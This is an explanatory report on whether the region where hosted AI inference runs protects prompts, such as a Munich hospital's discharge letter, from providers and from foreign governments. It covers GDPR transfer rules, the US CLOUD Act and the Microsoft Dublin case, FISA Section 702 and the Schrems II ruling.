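# Where AI inference runs and whether location protects prompts from governments and providers

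## Where a prompt goes and who can reach it

Most organisations that use a large language model do not run it themselves. They send a prompt over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, whose servers run the model and return an answer. Running a model to produce an answer is called inference. The servers can be in many different countries, and the customer cannot tell which from the answer. Prompts often contain medical, legal or official secrets, so hospitals, companies and governments have begun to ask for control over where prompts are processed. Providers now offer settings that restrict inference to a named region, and cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to public bodies.

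What these arrangements protect depends on how a service handles a request at each step. A public hospital in Munich, for example, might use a hosted model to summarise a discharge letter for the patient's family doctor. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication. Under Art. 27 (*Datenschutz*) of the BayKrG, the Bavarian Hospital Act, any detail about an identifiable patient counts as patient data, and a hospital may give such data to an outside firm for processing only if it makes sure that the firm keeps special safeguards against unauthorised use. Until 31 May 2022, Bavarian public hospitals could use only other hospitals to process medical patient data, which would have ruled out a commercial model host. *Auftragsverarbeitung bei bayerischen öffentlichen Krankenhäusern* (2022), by the state's data protection commissioner, the Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter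 für den Datenschutz, called that restriction no longer quite up to date.

### The path of one discharge letter

The hospital's software sends the letter over a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking, so someone who taps the cable sees only scrambled data. A server at the network edge decrypts the request, and from then on the letter exists as plaintext, meaning readable data. That server may belong to a company the hospital has never dealt with. OpenAI, for instance, uses the American network firm Cloudflare as a subcontractor, and Cloudflare's service decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and EU addresses inside the chosen region.

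A router then picks a machine with free capacity. Many services look for that capacity across several regions, which is called cross-region inference. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making model services more reliable, treats it as already routine and cites Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock as examples. How far the prompt can travel depends on a setting. Microsoft keeps a standard deployment within the geography the customer has chosen. A "DataZone" deployment in an EU country may send the prompt to any other EU member state, and a "Global" one may send it anywhere Microsoft runs the model. Under all three, stored data stay in the chosen geography.

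The file format can also matter. If a doctor uploads the letter to ChatGPT as a Word or PDF file, software running on ordinary processors must first extract the text. OpenAI's guide *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists this extraction among the steps that may happen outside the region even when the customer has switched on regional inference. The whole letter may therefore leave the region before the model receives any of it.

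Automatic classifiers also check the prompt and the answer for harmful content. Microsoft runs these checks in real time and stores no text in the classifiers. A hospital letter about an overdose or a stabbing can resemble harmful content, and flagged text can be stored and read by people. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files, which could include clinical photographs from a children's ward, for child sexual abuse material. It keeps suspected images for manual review, even for customers who have otherwise ruled out storage.

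The computation runs on GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Software splits the letter into word fragments, turns them into numbers and passes these through the model's layers. Ordinary GPUs do this on unencrypted values, so while the job runs, the letter is readable in the machine's memory, and an administrator with deep enough access to that machine could copy it. Confidential computing is an attempt to prevent this with hardware that hides data from the machine's own operator. Microsoft describes its models as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing of the prompt afterwards, but this description does not cover the systems around the model.

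For each word fragment in a prompt, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values. A service may keep these to save work when a later prompt opens with the same text. OpenAI may store them, encrypted, on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours. It lists this as one of the limits of zero data retention, the contract setting under which a provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Because the numbers are derived from the prompt, a cautious hospital would treat those computed from a patient letter as patient data.

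By the time the summary reaches the doctor's screen, the provider may hold a copy of it and of the prompt that produced it. Abuse-monitoring logs are copies of prompts and outputs that a provider keeps for a time to detect misuse. OpenAI creates them by default for most uses of its programming interface and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the law or a security need requires longer. The logs may also include results from OpenAI's classifiers. Some features also store the conversation so that the user can return to it, in certain cases until the customer deletes it.

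When Microsoft's system detects signs of misuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, first by AI models and then, where necessary, by employees. Those employees retrieve individual items by request number, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the employees work in the EEA. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring avoid both the storage and the human review, though automated review may continue. OpenAI can, after written notice, withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content.

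Someone can demand a copy of the prompt until the logs expire, the caches clear, and the hospital erases whatever it chose to store. A legal duty to preserve records can delay that deletion.

### Location, operator and readability

People who talk about "keeping data in Europe" often treat three questions as one: where the machine is, which company operates it and under whose law, and who can technically read the data.

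Two common product terms concern only location. Data residency is a commitment that stored content stays in a named region, and inference residency is a commitment that the model computation on a prompt runs in a named region. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* makes the same distinction between where a customer's prompts and outputs are stored and where its model Claude processes them. Anthropic's *Data residency* documents the two as independent settings, so a customer can fix one to a region without fixing the other. A promise that the hospital's data "rest" in Frankfurt therefore doesn't specify where a GPU will process the letter.

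Who operates a data centre matters as well as where it is, because a state can claim authority on more than one ground. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the territorial principle, by which a state governs what happens on its soil, from the nationality principle, by which it governs its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A data centre in Bavaria run by an American company can therefore fall under both German and American authority. To measure how common such overlaps are, the researchers collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because public sources named no operator for about half the projects, the data end in 2024, and investment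 is only a stand-in for computing capacity. Even so, they are evidence against assuming that a data centre is under local control because it is in the country.

The name of the model does not identify the operator either. When the hospital uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, Microsoft hosts it, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* notes that for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, processes the customer's data. The same letter sent to the same model can therefore end up with a different company, which has its own staff and logs. Sovereign clouds mainly address the question of who operates the service. They are cloud services designed to be free of foreign control in location, staff, ownership or law, and they differ widely in how many of these they cover.

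Who can read the letter depends on encryption keys, staff permissions and the design of the machine. An ordinary GPU needs plaintext even if its owner is German, and a German administrator can copy that text as easily as an American one. Microsoft lets customers encrypt stored data with their own key, but this doesn't protect the data during computation. The hospital can also send less data. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an identity-checking system for consumer credit in which an earlier step extracted only the fields the model needed and reduced the personal details in them. This method has limits for discharge letters, since a rare diagnosis and an admission date can identify a patient even without a name.

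Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code (SGB V) has governed cloud services in the statutory health system since 1 July 2024. The system covers around 90% of the population, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany Enacts Stricter Requirements for the Processing of Health Data*. BVMed, the German medical technology association, says the law requires an independent security attestation known as C5 type 2, processing only in permitted regions, an establishment in Germany for the body that processes the data, and adequate security measures. The German branch of a foreign group can meet the establishment requirement, and nothing on BVMed's list requires the operator to be free of foreign law.

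### Roles and transfers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns roles to the organizations along the path. The hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the personal data. The model host is its processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf and on its instructions. If the processor engages another company to handle the same data, as OpenAI does with Cloudflare, that company is a subprocessor. Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of lawful handling, and this requirement extends to subprocessors.

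Stricter rules apply when data go abroad. The GDPR does not define such a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer takes place when all of these hold:

1. A controller or processor, the exporter, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
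2. The exporter discloses the data, or otherwise makes them available, to another controller or processor, the importer.
3. The importer is in a country outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR applies to it as well.

Applied to the discharge letter, the test gives results that do not always match intuition.

| What happens to the letter | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends it to the Irish subsidiary of a US company, and nobody outside the EU has access | No | The importer is in the EU |
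| The subsidiary passes it to its US parent for processing | Yes | Companies in one group can count as separate parties |
| A support firm in India views it on a screen, while the file stays in Munich | Yes | Remote access makes the data available |
| A hospital doctor opens it on her laptop at a conference in Boston | No | She is part of the controller, so there is no importer |
| The subsidiary hands it to a US authority on request | Yes | The authority is a recipient outside the EEA |

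Whether a transfer occurs depends more on who receives the data than on where the server is. If an EU processor ran the letter on its own machine in Singapore, with no other company involved, there would be no transfer. The EDPB warns that such processing can still be unlawful, for example because of the risk of excessive government access there. Similarly, no transfer occurs when the hospital signs the contract with the Irish subsidiary, but the EDPB says that if foreign law could force the subsidiary to break the hospital's instructions, its reliability "may be in doubt", and the hospital must weigh that before engaging it. A subsidiary that did comply with such an order against instructions would itself become a controller, with a controller's liability.

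Chapter V of the GDPR offers three routes for a transfer. Article 45 allows data to move freely to countries with an adequacy decision, which is a European Commission finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the exporter can use the safeguards in Article 46, chiefly standard contractual clauses, which are model terms that the Commission has approved, or binding rules within a corporate group. The exporter must then check whether the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, add further measures if not, and stop the transfer if those also fail. Article 49 allows exceptions, such as those for legal claims or important public interests, but the EDPB interprets them narrowly and mainly for occasional transfers.

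### Orders from foreign authorities

Under Article 48, a foreign court judgment or agency decision that demands personal data from a company in the EU is enforceable there only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state's authorities ask another's for evidence. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply this to requests from police, intelligence services, tax offices and financial regulators. They also state that Article 48 does not itself permit a company to send anything. A company that wants to answer a foreign request needs a legal basis for the disclosure under Article 6 and, separately, one of the Chapter V routes. Unless EU or national law forbids it, a processor that receives a request must tell the controller without undue delay, and it should follow the controller's instructions. The Munich hospital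 should therefore normally hear of a demand that a foreign authority sends straight to its European host.

An American authority can also order the American parent to produce the letter, and the parent can then ask its Irish subsidiary for it. The EDPB considers that Article 48, the provision Europeans most often cite against foreign orders, does not apply in this case, because the authority and the parent are in the same country. The transfer from Ireland to the parent still needs a legal basis and a Chapter V route, which an adequacy decision may provide. Article 48 also cannot stop a foreign court from punishing a parent company at home for refusing. A provider in that position has to break one country's law or the other's, unless a Chapter V route is open to it.

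### Kinds of access

Five kinds of access can expose the letter, and they work through different parts of the path.

- A prosecutor or police force, usually with a court's authority, orders a company to produce stored records for a criminal case. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 extends such orders to data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls in any country.
- An intelligence service compels a provider to help it collect communications, generally in secret. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows this against foreigners abroad.
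- A party to a civil lawsuit demands evidence from its opponent, which American lawyers call discovery. If someone sues the provider, the prompts in its logs can become evidence even though the hospital has nothing to do with the dispute.
- The state where the machine stands sends officers into the data centre to take the hardware. They need no help from the operator to carry off a disk, but without the keys they may be unable to read it.
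- The provider's own employees read the text, whether in a misuse review, in a support case or without permission. No order is involved.

Moving the computation to Germany changes which state can seize the machine, but does not by itself change which courts have power over the provider's parent company. It can also change which employees may open a flagged prompt. At Microsoft, for example, reviewers for models deployed in the EEA also work there. Deleting prompts helps against any later demand for stored records, but not against an order to intercept requests as they arrive or an administrator who copies a prompt while the GPU is processing it.

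## The Microsoft warrant case and the CLOUD Act

Until 2018 it was unclear whether an American court could make an American company hand over data it kept in Europe. The dispute that led to the rule was about emails, but the rule covers any customer data a US provider stores, which very probably includes the prompts in an abuse-monitoring log.

### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking asked a court in New York for the contents of a customer's Microsoft email account. The magistrate judge, James Francis, found probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the customer was using the account for the drug trade, and issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act forbids companies that carry or process other people's data to disclose it except on listed grounds, and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure.

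Microsoft handed over the account records that it kept in the United States. The emails were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. Microsoft's system had moved them there because of the country the user gave when signing up, which nobody had checked. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *Microsoft Corp. v. United States*, staff at some of the company's American offices could collect data from any of its servers and bring them into the country. Microsoft could therefore have complied without sending anyone to Ireland, but it refused and asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that concerned the emails there.

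Francis refused to quash the warrant in 2014. He reasoned that this kind of warrant worked like a subpoena, an order to produce documents, because the company gathers the data itself and no officer enters its premises. American courts had long enforced subpoenas for papers abroad if the recipient controlled them. In *Marc Rich* (1983), for instance, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld a subpoena to a Swiss commodities trader. The district court agreed with Francis and, by arrangement between the parties, held Microsoft in contempt, which allowed the company to appeal.

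In July 2016 the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. The court presumed that a US statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and the government conceded at the hearing that the Stored Communications Act contained no such indication. The judges then had to decide whether a demand served in the United States for emails stored in Dublin applied the Act abroad. They held that it did, because the Act's main concern was users' privacy, and the intrusion would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would take the emails on the government's behalf. They also relied on the word "warrant", which has been tied to territory in American law for centuries. They reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant "warrant" and "subpoena" to be interchangeable, since it had used "subpoena" elsewhere in the same section for a weaker form of protection.

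The ruling made a server's location decisive, so a suspect in New York might put his mail beyond the reach of a warrant by picking a foreign country from a sign-up menu. In January 2017 the Second Circuit (2017) refused to rehear the case, over written dissents from four of its judges. Trial judges elsewhere declined to follow the ruling, and the lawyers Bitkower and Orpett cite decisions from that year in Wisconsin and California. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and it agreed.

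Before the U.S. Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, as part of a spending law, which the president signed on 23 March 2018. Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant for the same emails. On 17 April, in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, the Court held that no live dispute remained and vacated the lower court's judgment for Microsoft. That judgment therefore has no force today, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question it had agreed to hear.

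### What the Act requires

Section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, applies to providers of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service". They must meet their obligations to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and other records about a customer, that are "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

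Section 2713 extends providers' duties under the existing chapter on stored data to foreign servers, without changing when those duties arise or giving investigators a new type of order. The chapter covers records that a provider already has, so an order under it does not require Microsoft to start recording prompts that it would otherwise discard. A separate wiretap statute governs capturing messages as they arrive.

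*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) notes that the Act leaves "possession, custody, or control" undefined. American judges know the phrase from civil litigation, where some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material and others, including federal courts in New York, ask whether it can obtain it in practice. The practical test clearly covers the Dublin emails, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. Under the legal test, a judge would look at ownership, contracts and the power to give instructions, and a parent that owns all of its subsidiary will often meet that test too. The result can depend on who holds the administrator accounts or can give orders to the engineers, and the data centre's location may matter very little. The law firm CMS argues against alarm in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK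 Data Sovereignty*, from early 2026, but still considers a European subsidiary of an American group exposed.

The kind of order the government needs depends on the information it wants. The Second Circuit described this scheme as a pyramid, and the table shows how it applies to the Munich hospital.

| What investigators want | What the Stored Communications Act demands | Example from the hospital's account |
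|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | A subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval | The name on the contract and the means of payment |
| Other records without content | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Which models the account used |
| Content that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant from a judge, on probable cause | A recent discharge letter, if the host counts as a communication service |
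| Older content, and content held by a computing service | A warrant, or else a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | The same letter, if the host counts only as a computing service |

The protection in the last row is weaker on paper than most defenders of the Act suggest, because a prosecutor could ask for a patient's letter without showing probable cause. McCutcheon (2024) argues that the 180-day rule is unconstitutional. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails, and large providers now generally insist on one. OpenAI's American company discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

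A German hospital cannot count on all of these protections. *Warshak* rests on the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's houses in Mexico from an American search. So if the host is only a computing service, the hospital's expectation that prosecutors will get a warrant may depend more on company policy and prosecutors' habits than on a right the hospital could assert itself.

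A warrant at least prevents bulk collection, such as gathering every prompt that Bavarian hospitals have sent, because it must describe the particular things to be searched and seized.

### Grounds for refusing an order

A provider can always argue that an order lacks a proper basis or is too broad. The CLOUD Act added a motion for conflicts with foreign law. The provider can ask the court to quash or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign government's law. The judge then weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad, its ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way.

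But a provider can file this motion only if the foreign government has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Neither Germany nor the EU has one, so Microsoft could not file the motion to defend the Munich hospital, even if complying would clearly breach European law.

The provider would have to fall back on comity, the older practice of judges giving weight to the laws of other countries. According to CMS, comity can excuse a company that acted in good faith to avoid a conflict and still faces severe sanctions abroad. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has had to test this in court against a demand under the Act, and attributes this to American restraint towards European business data. The absence of cases is mildly reassuring about the past, but it also means that providers have no precedent to cite.

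Encryption can also help. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt customers' data or to be able to decrypt it. CMS concludes that a provider without the key probably cannot be forced to hand over anything useful. This reasoning applies well to an archive of encrypted files, but much less well to a hosted model, which needs plaintext to work, or to abuse-monitoring logs, which are useful only if the provider can read them.

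The data-sharing agreements, called executive agreements, were meant to reduce such conflicts. They let police in a partner country request content directly from an American provider. The partner must respect human rights and privacy and may not target US persons. It must also lift any blocking statute (a law that forbids companies to give data to foreign authorities outside official channels) that would prevent US authorities from getting data in return. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists two agreements so far, with the United Kingdom (signed in 2019, in force since 2022) and Australia (signed in 2021, in force since 2024), and reports talks with Canada. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* notes that the older mutual legal assistance treaties remain in use alongside these agreements.

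The EU and the United States announced formal negotiations in September 2019. The talks then paused for several years, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a policy paper from the think tank's digital research lab, DFRLab, reports that events in 2026 froze them. An agreement would help the hospital by letting its provider file the special motion, but the EU would probably have to give up part of the legal barrier on which the motion would rely.

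### Whether a model host counts as a provider

Congress wrote the two categories of provider in 1986, with email and rented computer time in mind, but the second category fits AI inference fairly well. The Second Circuit described a remote computing service as one that either gave customers time on its machines or processed data they sent in and returned the results. A hospital that sends a letter to a model and receives a summary is using a very similar service.

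Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, goes further in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated the words people type into a search engine as content. By that reasoning, prompts and the model's answers are content too. She cites a paper by the surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell that reaches a similar result from the legislative history. In *Old Doctrines New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie reports that a panel of practitioners also agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

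The American government seems to share this view. In 2025 a Homeland Security Investigations agent cited the Stored Communications Act in a sworn application for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies to AI companies, though she admits that the agent may have copied an old template. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) says only that investigators may already be using the Act to seek some chatbot data.

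The statute's rules on compelling a computing service might not cover some services. They apply to content that the service holds solely to provide storage or processing, and exclude content that its terms let it read for other purposes. A consumer chatbot that trains on its users' conversations might fail that test. A business contract that forbids training comes closer to meeting it, although a lawyer could argue about whether prompts that the provider reads to detect misuse qualify.

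A European customer would be worse off if its model host fell outside the Act. Prosecutors could then use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which they can issue without a judge, and under *Marc Rich* and similar cases it would reach whatever the company controls, on any continent. The Second Circuit accepted this even while ruling for Microsoft, saying that subpoenas may require the production of communications stored overseas, although warrants at that time could not. The host would also escape the Act's ban on disclosing content to others. *From Prompt to Production* (2026), an article for Colorado lawyers, explains that this ban limits what opposing parties in civil suits can demand from a chatbot company.

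The remaining protection would be the Constitution. American courts have often held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether that applies to chat histories. The Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie v. United States*, about phone location data that Google had stored. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, reads the Court's reasoning as favouring chatbot users, though the holding does not cover chat logs. Any benefit to a hospital abroad is doubtful because the Fourth Amendment gives foreigners outside the United States little protection.

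### A warrant for the discharge letter

Suppose American prosecutors investigating a smuggling ring learn that one of its couriers fell ill in Munich after swallowing packets of cocaine. The hospital ran his discharge letter through an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts in the EU. A filter flagged the passage about drugs, and Microsoft's misuse-monitoring system kept a copy.

Investigators can require Microsoft to preserve existing records that might otherwise be deleted before they can obtain them. Section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act lets them do this without going to a judge, for 90 days and for another 90 on renewal. A short retention period therefore offers less protection than it seems to once investigators take an interest in a particular account.

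Next they apply to an American judge for a warrant and must show probable cause. Because the account belongs to a hospital with thousands of other patients, the warrant should cover only material about the courier. An agent then serves it on Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State, without any American officer entering Germany or any German judge seeing the request.

Microsoft may ask the government to approach the hospital instead, and many cloud providers promise their customers reasonable efforts to do so. If the government declines, Microsoft has to search. The search should find nothing when the hospital has permission to opt out of stored monitoring and uses no feature that saves conversations, but in this case a copy exists. Having reviewers in Europe won't defeat the warrant if Microsoft's parent company can instruct them to retrieve the text or can reach it with its own tools.

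Microsoft would then be caught between the warrant and the GDPR, whose Article 48 does not help against an order served on the American parent. German criminal law also punishes outside service providers who reveal patient secrets, which might worry staff in Germany. Microsoft would base a comity argument on these facts, with an uncertain outcome. Section 2705 also allows an American court to forbid a provider to tell its customer about a warrant, so the hospital might never learn that anyone had read the letter.

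The first step is the least certain, because American investigators would need to know that the hospital used a hosted model and that a copy had survived. In most cases, asking the German authorities for the hospital's own file would be simpler.

### The testimony in the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, managers of Microsoft France testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data entrusted to Microsoft by public bodies would never go to the American government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux replied that he could not, and added that this had never happened.

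Opponents of American clouds have quoted the first half of that answer ever since, but it revealed nothing new about the law. Any American provider that gave the guarantee would have been promising to disobey section 2713. The second half is more informative because it is a sworn statement about seven years of practice under the Act. However, American agents serve their orders on the parent company, sometimes with a ban on disclosure, so Carniaux, as a manager of the French subsidiary, may not know about every order.

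### What the transparency reports count

The cloud companies' own figures are consistent with Carniaux's second remark. According to Microsoft figures cited by CMS, the company received 173 requests from law enforcement agencies worldwide for enterprise cloud customers' data in the second half of 2024. It gave American law enforcement content from five enterprise customers outside the United States whose data it also stored outside the country. None of the five was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. From 2020, when it began tracking, through the first half of 2025, Amazon reported no disclosure to the US government of business or government content that Amazon Web Services stored outside the United States. CMS gives no comparable figure for Google.

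Five customers in six months is very few for a company of Microsoft's size, but it shows that American authorities do use the power against foreign businesses with data abroad. So far, the businesses in Microsoft's count have been outside Europe.

These counts cover less than a hospital might assume:

- They concern business customers. A doctor who pastes a letter into a personal chatbot account is a consumer and does not appear.
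- Microsoft's five are customers whose data were outside the United States. A European firm that had chosen an American region would not be among them.
- They count content, and leave out records of who used an account and when.
- They describe requests in criminal matters. Providers report intelligence orders separately, and American law allows them to do so only in broad ranges.
- They come from cloud companies. If the hospital sends its letters directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, the demands it should worry about go to those firms, and neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's figures would show them.

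### Whether the risk is overstated

The American government has long maintained that the CLOUD Act changed very little. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its 2017 request for the Supreme Court to hear the Dublin case, described the Second Circuit's ruling as a break with settled practice. According to the petition, subpoenas already reached records abroad, and providers had routinely produced foreign-stored data in response to warrants. The history mostly supports this, since location protected emails in only one judicial circuit for less than two years, and other courts had refused to follow the ruling.

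The Act did, however, close off an argument that providers could make before 2018, that storing data on a foreign server put it out of reach. Microsoft had won on that point. A provider with a European customer is now left with an untested argument based on comity. A hospital that chooses a Frankfurt region to escape American warrants can therefore no longer count on the server's location to protect its data.

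CMS argues against alarm because, in practice, a judge must approve a warrant, bulk collection is not allowed, and disclosures are rare. It also cites a rule that prosecutors must get approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before seeking data abroad. Other states, including Britain and Belgium, have comparable powers, and a Canadian court has ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce data from European servers. CMS recommends that organisations sort their work by sensitivity and use sovereign clouds only for work that needs them.

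Most of this is sound, but some of it is weaker than it seems. CMS says the Act is meant to help investigate serious crime, but the warrant rule covers evidence of any crime. The office that approves requests follows internal rules that a later administration could change without Congress. The comparison with other countries is fair as a matter of law but matters less in practice, because few of those countries have cloud companies with the reach abroad that Richardson and colleagues found for American ones.

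European critics object instead that one state's courts can decide alone about data in another, whereas a treaty request would go through the authorities of the country where the data are. They are less reassured by a provider's promise to fight because the Act gives the provider no special motion based on EU law. A government that buys cloud services for decades also has to consider how a future American administration might behave, and the 2024 disclosures are little evidence of that.

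The argument has since become a trade dispute. On 23 November 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, instructed American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the Act and to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December, according to a Reuters report summarised by EconoTimes (2026). Rubio's memo said such objections were used to justify rules that could shut American firms out of public contracts. It cited SecNumCloud, a French security label that requires protection against legal demands from outside the EU, and the European Commission's proposed cloud law. It also said the Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". That point has some force, since a warrant requires a judge, probable cause and a described target, but it does not answer the European objection that the judge is American.

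For the Munich hospital, the record suggests that a CLOUD Act warrant for a patient's letter is unlikely, and even less likely if the provider stores no prompts. The same record is less reassuring for a defence ministry. A foreign government that wanted the ministry's prompts would probably want them for intelligence rather than as trial evidence, and a separate law lets American agencies collect intelligence without probable cause or a warrant for each target.

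## Schrems II, US surveillance law and inference hosted in the EU

That separate law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Together with an older presidential order, it led the EU's highest court in 2020 to annul the main legal basis for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Both are also relevant to prompts that a US-owned provider processes in Frankfurt.

### How the agencies collect

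Congress drafted FISA in 1978 to exclude foreigners outside the United States. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2023), many terrorists and other intelligence targets abroad were using American internet companies by 2008. The secret court that oversees FISA had begun to insist on approving each target, and the Bush administration complained that this took too many resources.

Section 702, which Congress added that year, replaced individual approval with a yearly one. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure:

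1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It sets out how the agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans and search what they collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year.
3. The agencies choose the targets themselves. Each must be a non-US person whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States.
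4. The government directs communications and cloud companies to help collect the targets' communications.

Under FISA Section 702, US agencies choose targets without a judge approving each one, and designate them by an identifier such as an email address or phone number. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy community anoni.net, gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets for 2025. House Intelligence Committee Democrats describe them as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. The legal definition of foreign intelligence is broader and includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign affairs, so an official in a European ministry can become a target without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

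Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers most intelligence collection outside FISA, chiefly abroad. It requires no court approval and allows bulk collection, in which an agency takes in a whole stream of traffic without first picking targets. It does not let an agency force a company to help, so the agency has to tap a cable, break into a system or work with a friendly government.

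### What the Court held in 2020

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary passed his data to its American parent. His first case led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the Safe Harbour arrangement in 2015. The European Court of Human Rights recounts what followed in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*. In May 2016 the commissioner took the provisional view that American law gave EU citizens no adequate legal remedy, and that contract clauses could not fix this because they did not bind American authorities. An Irish court referred the case to the CJEU, which gave the judgment known as Schrems II on 16 July 2020 (CJEU, 2020).

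The Court annulled Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision that had replaced Safe Harbour, on two grounds.

One ground for the Schrems II ruling was proportionality. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that interferes with privacy must itself set clear and precise limits on the interference, and may go no further than strictly necessary. The judges found no such limits in Section 702 where the targets were foreigners. The European Commission had acknowledged in its decision that the US surveillance court approved programmes but did not assess whether the agencies had properly targeted individuals. Executive Order 12333 let the agencies read data travelling to the United States through Atlantic cables without any judicial review, and the judges found the scope of that bulk collection insufficiently defined. A directive that President Obama issued in 2014 limited the agencies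 but gave Europeans no rights enforceable in court.

The Court's other ground for striking down Privacy Shield was redress. The Charter entitles people to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. The Commission had conceded that American remedies did not cover some of the agencies' legal powers, including the executive order. It had also conceded that courts dismissed claims by people who could not show standing, which is very hard for someone who does not know whether an agency has read their messages. Privacy Shield offered an ombudsperson in the State Department instead, but the Court held that this official was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

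The Court upheld standard contractual clauses but required exporters to check the destination country's law before relying on them. It struck down Privacy Shield with no grace period, so a hospital that relied on it to use an American host on 15 July had no valid adequacy decision the next day.

### The Data Privacy Framework and Latombe

The United States responded to Schrems II with Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of stated objectives, and it covers collection under both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. It also lets Europeans complain through their national data protection authority. A civil liberties officer in the American intelligence service investigates, and the complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the result. Complainants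 do not have to prove that anyone spied on them, and the reply neither confirms nor denies surveillance.

On this basis, the European Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. This adequacy decision covers only American companies that publicly commit to its privacy rules. The US Department of Commerce counts more than 3,700 participants.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025. On independence, the judges relied on the rule that the Attorney General can dismiss members of the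 review court only for cause, and on the ban on improper influence. On bulk collection, they read Schrems II as requiring judicial review, which could come after collection, and accepted that the review court could provide it.

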